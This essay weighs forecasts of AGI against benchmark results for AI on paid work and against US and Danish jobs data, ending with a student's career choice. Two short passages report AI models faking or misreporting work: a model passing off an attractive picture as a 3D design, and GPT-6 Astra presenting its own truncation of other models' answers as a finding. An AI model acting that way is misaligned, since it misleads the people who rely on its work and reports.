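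The labs' leaders have probably done best at forecasting their own decisions, since they control what their companies buy but not, for example, when a hospital reorganises its radiology department. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the leading labs had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI and would spend hundreds of billions in 2026. The exact total is hard to check because the same data centres also serve customers, but the contracts signed since then are consistent with the rise he forecast.

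### Forecasts that AI overtook

Sceptics and neutral forecasters have made mistakes too, mostly by underestimating what AI would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

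One such miss proves little. The tournament had 172 questions, and if a forecaster correctly gave 2.3% to each of 172 events, about four of them would happen. Repeated misses in the same direction matter more, and forecasts of AI capability have shown that pattern.

In autumn 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The fluid-flow problem that OpenAI's agents solved was one of these seven mathematical problems, which each carried a $1 million reward. A mathematician who had been working on it disputes the credit, but his own later proof was also heavily AI-assisted, so the event happened either way. That outcome is consistent with a 60% forecast, but if the experts had spread the 60% evenly over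 15 years, they would have put the chance of success in the first year at only 4%.

The statistician Nate Silver predicted in 2025 that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems had reached a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters, as Cowen expected and about a decade earlier than Silver did (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

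Sceptics who argue from principle have fared worse than those who gave probabilities. Market Monetarist argued in early 2026 that language models can't produce original insight "by definition", because they reproduce the average of what people have written. Seven months later, AI agents had solved a problem whose solution nobody had written. The same article made a stronger case about offices, describing business leaders who were eager to adopt AI but had barely started a year later, because other things came up and they didn't want to abandon their company's culture.

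### What a median of 2050 means

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel returned to the question of when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The labs' forecasts are earlier, running from a few years to the end of the decade, but they partly address a different question, so the gap is not purely disagreement.

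Under the panel's definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically valuable tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. OpenAI's Charter requires only "most" work. If AI surpassed the best people in 299 of 300 non-physical occupations, AGI wouldn't exist by the panel's definition, but OpenAI could plausibly announce it, at least if it counted only work done at a screen. However, the panel leaves out physical work, which the Charter includes. The panel also measures people's performance as of 2025, while the Charter doesn't specify a date.

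The dates also assume that most of the panel's members will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, so the panel is more sceptical than the 2050 date implies. Even so, a 20% chance within 13 years of something that would transform office work worldwide is high enough to matter to a 20-year-old.

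Some evidence suggests that these dates are too late. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take skilled humans 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, and at that rate a model would go from three hours to eight in about five months. That doubling time is for tasks that models complete half the time, so the 80% figure may grow more slowly, but it would have to grow far more slowly to take until 2030.

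Over nine months, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts did. Most individuals barely changed their minds, though, and Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Some experts expect AGI within a few years and others hardly expect it at all, a split that a median can hide.

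Forecasters who follow AI research more closely tend to give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which models how AI might speed up its own development, tries to predict when a lab would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its dates had become slightly earlier. This milestone is easier to interpret than AGI because it describes a choice a company might face, but it covers only one occupation, the one in which AI has advanced furthest.

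### Errors about capability and errors about adoption

Forecasters outside the labs have tended to underestimate the technology, while people inside the labs have tended to overestimate how quickly employers would use it. Altman admitted he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4. Some insiders, including Hinton and Amodei, also expected capabilities to arrive sooner than they did. But Amodei's prediction about code was off by months, while superforecasters considered the Olympiad result almost impossible three years before it happened.

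The pattern is based on few cases, and most of the capability surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They are weak evidence that AI will also outpace forecasts about social work or plumbing. People also remember bold forecasts better than dull ones, which makes both groups look worse at forecasting than they are.

Still, an outsider can correct for the two errors separately. Suppose the head of a lab says in 2026 that AI will do the bookkeeping at half of all companies by 2028. The outsider might accept that the software will be good enough by 2029, a year late. If a fifth of the companies still using human bookkeepers then switch each year, half will have switched by about 2032. If only a tenth switch each year, it will take until about 2035. The assumed switching rate affects the date more than the extra year for the technology does, and the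 lab's executives know much less about employers than about software.

Sceptics can make a similar mistake by treating slow adoption as proof that the technology has failed. Market Monetarist compares AI to the internet of the mid-1990s, when companies put up websites with little more than a phone number, and estimates that online shopping took another 15 to 20 years to break through. On that estimate, the low use of online shopping by 2000 was a poor guide to the next fifteen years.

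## Tests of AI systems on paid work

Employers adopt software slowly, so workplace use is a poor guide to how good the software is. Researchers can find out sooner by giving AI systems the kind of work that people already do for pay and comparing the results. Scores vary widely between tests. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test but produced acceptable work on only 6% of the projects in another.

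### GDPval

OpenAI designed the test on which GPT-5.5 did so well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task gives instructions for producing something a manager might ask for, such as a spreadsheet or a legal brief. Other professionals in the same field compare the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and either pick the better one or call it a tie.

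When OpenAI published the test in autumn 2025, the best model won or tied a little under half the time. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures include ties, so GPT-5.5 may have beaten the expert in fewer than 84.9% of comparisons. If ties made up 30 percentage points, for example, it won only about 55%. The score also counts all losses equally, although an employer would care far more about a tax return with an invented deduction than about a dull slide deck.

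### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, built a test from whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published the first results in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The projects average at least 25 hours and about $580 each. In one, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept them as at least as good.

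When the benchmark launched, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The newest scores, from July 2026, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, so the best available models would probably do better.

The testers tried hard not to underestimate the models. They gave each one up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every project used the full amount, each acceptable one would cost about $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer's fee. An employer could lower that cost by giving the model only the types of project it is good at, but would still have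 to pay someone to check the results.

AI systems' work is hard to check. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI is still weak at operating that kind of software. A lab that used a judge like this one in training could reward its models for faking work.

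### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

Some of the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores comes from differences in the work tested. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D design, video or audio, and a model has to use graphical software to do them. GDPval has more of the written and numerical work that language models are good at.

The freelance projects are also bigger. A client who orders a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a new bathroom won't accept the job if only the floor plan is right. In GDPval, each of the three might be a separate task, and a model that did two of them well would score 67%.

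Both tests are less messy than a real job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews them along with APEX-Agents, which has multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A bookkeeper, for example, also has to chase a client for a lost receipt and notice that a supplier's bank details have changed. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more context, which suggests that they would do worse for a manager who gives vague instructions.

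Epoch AI tried to capture more of the mess of real work by testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about those models. None of the six models tested in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch's standard.

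Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff set the standards. It also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can already do lowers the average score, so 65% probably understates how well AI would do on Epoch's work as a whole.

### METR's time horizons

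METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance falls to 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

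The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues calculated the horizon's doubling time of 3.6 months. Their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 170 hours by about September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

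The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Long tasks are the main difficulty, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

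Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours. Her original guess therefore looks close, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

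A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the gains at longer task lengths on METR's chart more impressive than the early ones.

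It is less clear how far the trend applies outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart's tasks are too unrealistic for it to be treated as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for its freelance projects but couldn't, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

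METR's newest tests also include work that a computer can't mark. METR's staff judged that every evaluation AI models designed for them was useless, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Epoch AI similarly found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics.

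### From 50% to the reliability an employer needs

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. METR also calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was only about an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. On the same curve, 95% reliability would correspond to tasks of about four minutes. The curve is less trustworthy for such short tasks, since Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but requiring more reliability clearly makes the tasks a model can complete much shorter.

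Small error rates matter because jobs consist of many steps. Suppose a bookkeeping job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model does each step correctly 95% of the time. If no one checks the work, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To get the whole job right 99% of the time, the model would need to do each step correctly 99.9% of the time, making one error in 1,000 steps instead of one in 20.

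Checking each step and redoing the ones that fail can achieve much of this without a better model. The table assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that the model gets one retry.

| Checking after each step | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 96% | 66% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches every error | 99.75% | 98% |
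| Catches every error, but half the retries fail | 97.5% | 78% |

In the last row, the model tends to repeat its mistake, perhaps because it has misread the client's instructions. A check that catches every error is still valuable, because the software can stop and call a person instead of sending out bad accounts.

The model could also do the whole job five times. If its failures were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one attempt was right. In programming, running the code may show which attempt is right, but a client who receives five marketing plans has to read them all and may still choose badly. A model with the same error rate could therefore replace people in one job but only assist them in another.

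### Labs that set their own exams

OpenAI's decision to build GDPval is evidence that it aims to automate most economically valuable work. The test scores models on producing a professional's finished work, in occupations from the largest parts of the economy. A company that only wanted to make tools for professionals would have more reason to score professionals using its software. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money experts could save by using models under human oversight. But OpenAI has since trained a model for this kind of work as well as measuring it. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it credits the model's results partly to "targeted training for professional environments".

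OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the models and decides which scores to advertise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) replaced the win rate against professionals with a rating from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm compares models' work on 220 tasks and gives each model a chess-style rating based on its wins and losses against other models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes one DeepSeek model's rating at 1600. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866, which by the usual chess formula means it would beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. No human professionals are rated on this scale, so it can't show how close any model is to replacing one.

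When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave no separate GDPval score. It may have had good reasons, since a test on which models score 85% has little room left to show improvement, and professional graders are expensive. In July, OpenAI had also published a GDPval-AA rating for Anthropic's Fable 5 that was slightly above its own model's, which suggests that it doesn't report only favorable results.

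The choice of test can make the same progress look large or small. On AutomationBench, OpenAI's score rose from 18.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% with GPT-6 Astra two months later. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, it rose only from 53.6% to 59.3%. OpenAI also reported scores on internal tests of design and data science, which outsiders can't repeat.

Companies that supply the labs have their own interest in test results. Mercor, which runs APEX-Agents, sells labs training exercises from professionals. Its *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%. It isn't obvious which way Mercor's interest would bias the test, because a high score suggests that training on such exercises works, while a low score suggests that labs need to buy more of them.

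The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI chose the wrong occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their test covers 11 of these fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, property and insurance. The best model scored 12% at the start of November. Three weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and added that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its cost for many tasks. GDPx may be a better guide than OpenAI's test for someone investing in a lab, but it can't show whether AI is close to outperforming people at most paid work, because it leaves out ordinary occupations.

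### How close this is to "most"

The answer depends heavily on the test. In the imaginary economy used earlier, forty computer workers earn $4 million of the $6.4 million paid in wages. If AI outperformed people at 85% of the computer work, measured by pay, that would be $3.4 million of work, or 53% of all wages, which would narrowly satisfy the Charter's definition of AGI. If it outperformed them at only 15.8%, the share would be 10%. The 85% figure is too high, since it counts ties and applies a score on separate tasks to whole jobs. The 15.8% figure dates from July and comes from a set of projects with an unusual amount of design and video, so it is probably too low.

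The results make it likely that AI can outperform people at a large share of separate, well-specified computer tasks, but they don't show that it can do a whole job. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, calls the newest models "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), but only by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

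The evidence suggests fast progress, but it is uncertain whether it will come gradually or in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US labour market, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. They found steady improvement across a broad range of tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, people in many occupations will see AI get gradually better at parts of their work, and will have some warning before it can do the rest.

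The Remote Labor Index offers a way to check Suleyman's forecast about most professional tasks, which has a deadline of August 2027. The best score would have to more than triple from its July 2026 level to pass 50%. It rose sixfold in the nine months to July 2026, so he could be right, but the remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI can already complete. Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do the work of the sixty manual workers in the imaginary economy, because none of these tests requires a machine to lift a patient or rewire a house.

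## Jobs data, public opinion and the choices of workers

If AI can already do many separate office tasks, employers may have started to hire fewer people for them. The US unemployment rate shows little sign of this. It was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank in a month when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs. The national unemployment rate can also hide a large change in one small group.

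### Young workers in exposed occupations

The payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers, has records detailed enough for researchers to look for such a group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how susceptible their tasks are to language models. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, for example, have relatively high exposure.

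The study found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it grew by about 10% in the three least exposed fifths and fell by about 11% in the two most exposed. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 by the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

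The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, with no similar decline where they mostly use it for help. One would expect this if software were replacing beginners, since a company can stop recruiting trainees more easily than dismiss experienced staff.

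Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education, the smaller figure is the fairer estimate. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

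The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic and were losing ground to other jobs well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But they were roughly back to their usual position by then and kept falling behind for more than three years afterwards, so a return to normal can't be the whole explanation. Rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring don't explain much either, because the result barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for interest rates and left out computer occupations.

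The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because ADP's clients tend to be larger than typical firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 points in ADP's payroll data, but by only about 2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, where the true figure could have been zero. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that later figures from the monthly household survey are compatible with the payroll result, although the definitions and dates differ.

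### Studies that find little change

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly looks for AI's effects across the US workforce. Its October 14, 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In a Brookings article about their first study, the researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk, but after 33 months they saw mostly stability.

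Yale's result is compatible with the payroll study because so few workers are aged 22 to 25. They make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the affected workers were less than 6% of all employees. A gap of 21 percentage points in a group that small amounts to at most 1.2% of total employment, which other changes in the economy could easily hide. Yale's data are good evidence against mass replacement of office workers, but they can't rule out that beginners are finding it harder to start a career.

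Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, knew which employers had adopted AI, which ADP's data don't show. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, customer support and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how much the earnings of chatbot users and similar non-users had changed since before ChatGPT. The estimated effects were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either earnings or hours.

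Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the gap, though it isn't conclusive. A firm might hold back on hiring because it expects to use AI later, or shrink because it is losing customers to a rival that already uses it. The records also end in December 2024, when workers were mostly using chatbots rather than agents that can work for hours.

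Workers' tasks were changing even though their pay and hours weren't. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output.

Two studies of American graduates also seem to conflict. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when many were looking for a first job. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high for the season, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively searching.

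*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) instead measures how exposed each college major is to AI, based on the jobs its graduates usually took before ChatGPT. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's measure would miss a graduate who hoped to be a financial analyst and now works in a shop, because that graduate is employed.

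AI probably accounts for some of the fall in hiring of beginners, but nobody has established how much. Dario Amodei has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. The 19% shortfall is far smaller than that, even if AI caused all of it, though his forecast runs until 2030.

### When employers blame AI

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month.

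Companies can have reasons to blame AI for cuts it didn't cause. According to Fairlie and Wu, Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. He has an interest in defending AI's reputation, but his suspicion is reasonable, since shareholders would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people. A company may also cut staff to pay for its AI spending, in which case AI is a cause of the layoffs even though no software is doing the work of the people who were laid off.

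Employers' statements also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people in customer service and 15% of them leave each year. If software lets it stop replacing them, it will have about 720 after two years without laying anyone off, and Goldman's count will not include the lost jobs. If a rival dismisses 280 people after losing a big client and attributes the layoffs to AI, the count will rise by 280. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the monthly average in its count of layoffs.

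In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described the same pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring. As Anthropic's customers, these companies are not typical employers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. By August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

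The monthly figures are another reason for caution. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people could not have fallen that much in five months. More likely, a few large employers dominated the May figure, or companies became less willing to mention AI as the public turned against it.

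The count could also mislead in the next recession. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace about one in 11 workers, and he found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In a downturn, an employer might make cuts that AI had made possible years earlier and truthfully say that sales were down. Any law that makes employers report AI layoffs will face the same problem of deciding which cause counts.

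### Help or replacement in Claude's usage data

The Anthropic Economic Index regularly classifies what people do with Claude. Anthropic compiles it from its own users' sessions, so it leaves out other companies' models. Anthropic also decides how to label the use of a product it sells.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52% of conversations in a November 2025 sample were augmentation, which includes learning and getting feedback, and 45% were automation. However, Anthropic found that automation remained dominant in requests that businesses' own software sends to Claude. Such software can run without a person present to discuss the work, as when a program sorts invoices overnight.

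For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) scored Claude's decision-making autonomy from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in its chat and office products. The median chat for writing a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same task contained one human prompt. About two-thirds of the overall difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same tasks. If more users switch from chat to agents, a good deal of work could move from augmentation to automation without any improvement in the underlying model.

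People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many user turns as those from the worst-paid third. Claude also produced more per turn, but not at the expense of the user's involvement. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than replacement.

The labels "augmentation" and "automation" don't measure what happens to jobs. If ten accountants using AI can do the work of fifteen, and their firm can't find more clients, five people could lose their jobs even though the AI use counts as augmentation. When a café owner asks Claude to translate a menu that she would never have paid anyone to translate, that counts as automation, but nobody loses a job. The index also counts each conversation once, whether it covers a two-minute question or a day's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index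 to identify the occupations where AI mostly replaces work, so their finding about those occupations depends partly on Anthropic's labels, although the finding held for both the early and the later releases of the index.

### What the public expects

In August 2026, Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults about AI's future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public (*The AI expectations gap*, October 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it will improve.

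Anthropic's staff know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but labs also attract people who expect rapid progress, and many employees own shares. The poll is better evidence that the aim is sincere, because people who expect a Nobel-level discovery within about four years presumably don't regard AGI as a slogan. It doesn't forecast what will happen to ordinary jobs, since a machine could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a payroll department.

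The public has modest expectations for AI in science but is worried about its effect on jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than 70% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess* (2025). The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the AI experts it surveyed. These views are consistent, because people can doubt that AI will ever do Nobel-winning research and still expect employers to replace workers with mediocre software.

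People who use AI heavily are less gloomy. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 regular Claude users to records of what they did with it. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security, while people early in their careers worried most about losing their jobs. The respondents don't represent all workers, because about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Heavy users may also be optimistic because their jobs were already secure enough for them to experiment.

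It is unclear whether predictions of job losses change what people do. A Goldman Sachs economist quoted by Fortune (2026) said students have historically taken a few years to adjust their choice of major to graduates' job prospects, but may be adjusting faster now because AI disruption is so prominent. In *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found no sign of students avoiding degrees exposed to AI. It suggested that one reason may be that the evidence on jobs is still too unclear for students to know which subjects to prefer.

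### A student choosing a career

A student who misjudges whether AI will automate a job can lose income whichever way she is wrong. In a hypothetical example, she is choosing between accounting, which pays $70,000 a year, and work as an electrician, which pays $60,000. If AI automates most accounting, she expects accounting graduates to end up in other jobs that pay $40,000. Over ten years, she would lose $100,000 by becoming an electrician if accounting isn't automated, and $200,000 by choosing accounting if it is.

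A cheaper option would be to study accounting and spend $5,000 on getting experience in work that is harder to automate, such as working directly with clients. Suppose this would recover half of her loss if automation came. The table shows, for each outcome, how much worse off each choice would leave her than the best choice.

| Choice | Loss if automation doesn't come | Loss if it does |
|---|---|---|
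| Accounting | $0 | $200,000 |
| Accounting plus client experience | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| Electrician | $100,000 | $0 |

The middle option has the lowest expected loss if she puts the chance of automation between 5% and 47.5%. Below that range, accounting alone is best, and above it, becoming an electrician is. These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but modest preparation is worthwhile over a wide range of forecasts, so she may not need to know whose forecast is right.

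Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice. This offers some support for choosing practical experience, though it is only a correlation.

The damage might not last for her whole career. Americans who graduated into large recessions earned about 10% less in their first year, and most of the effect faded within seven years. But unlike a recession, software that can do a junior accountant's job will not go away.

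### Why tasks matter more than the lab's aim

A lab that sincerely wants to automate most work presumably wants to automate both accounting and electrical work, so knowing its aim does little to help a student choose between the two.

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab is sincere. If the lab is sincere, she thinks it has a 50% chance of automating most accounting within ten years and a 5% chance of doing the same for electrical work. For simplicity, she assumes that no other lab will do it and that employers will adopt whatever works. Her overall chance of automation is then 30% for accounting and 3% for electrical work. If strong evidence of sincerity raised her first estimate from 60% to 92%, those chances would rise to 46% and about 5%. Accounting would still be ten times as risky, and the middle option in the table would still be her best choice.

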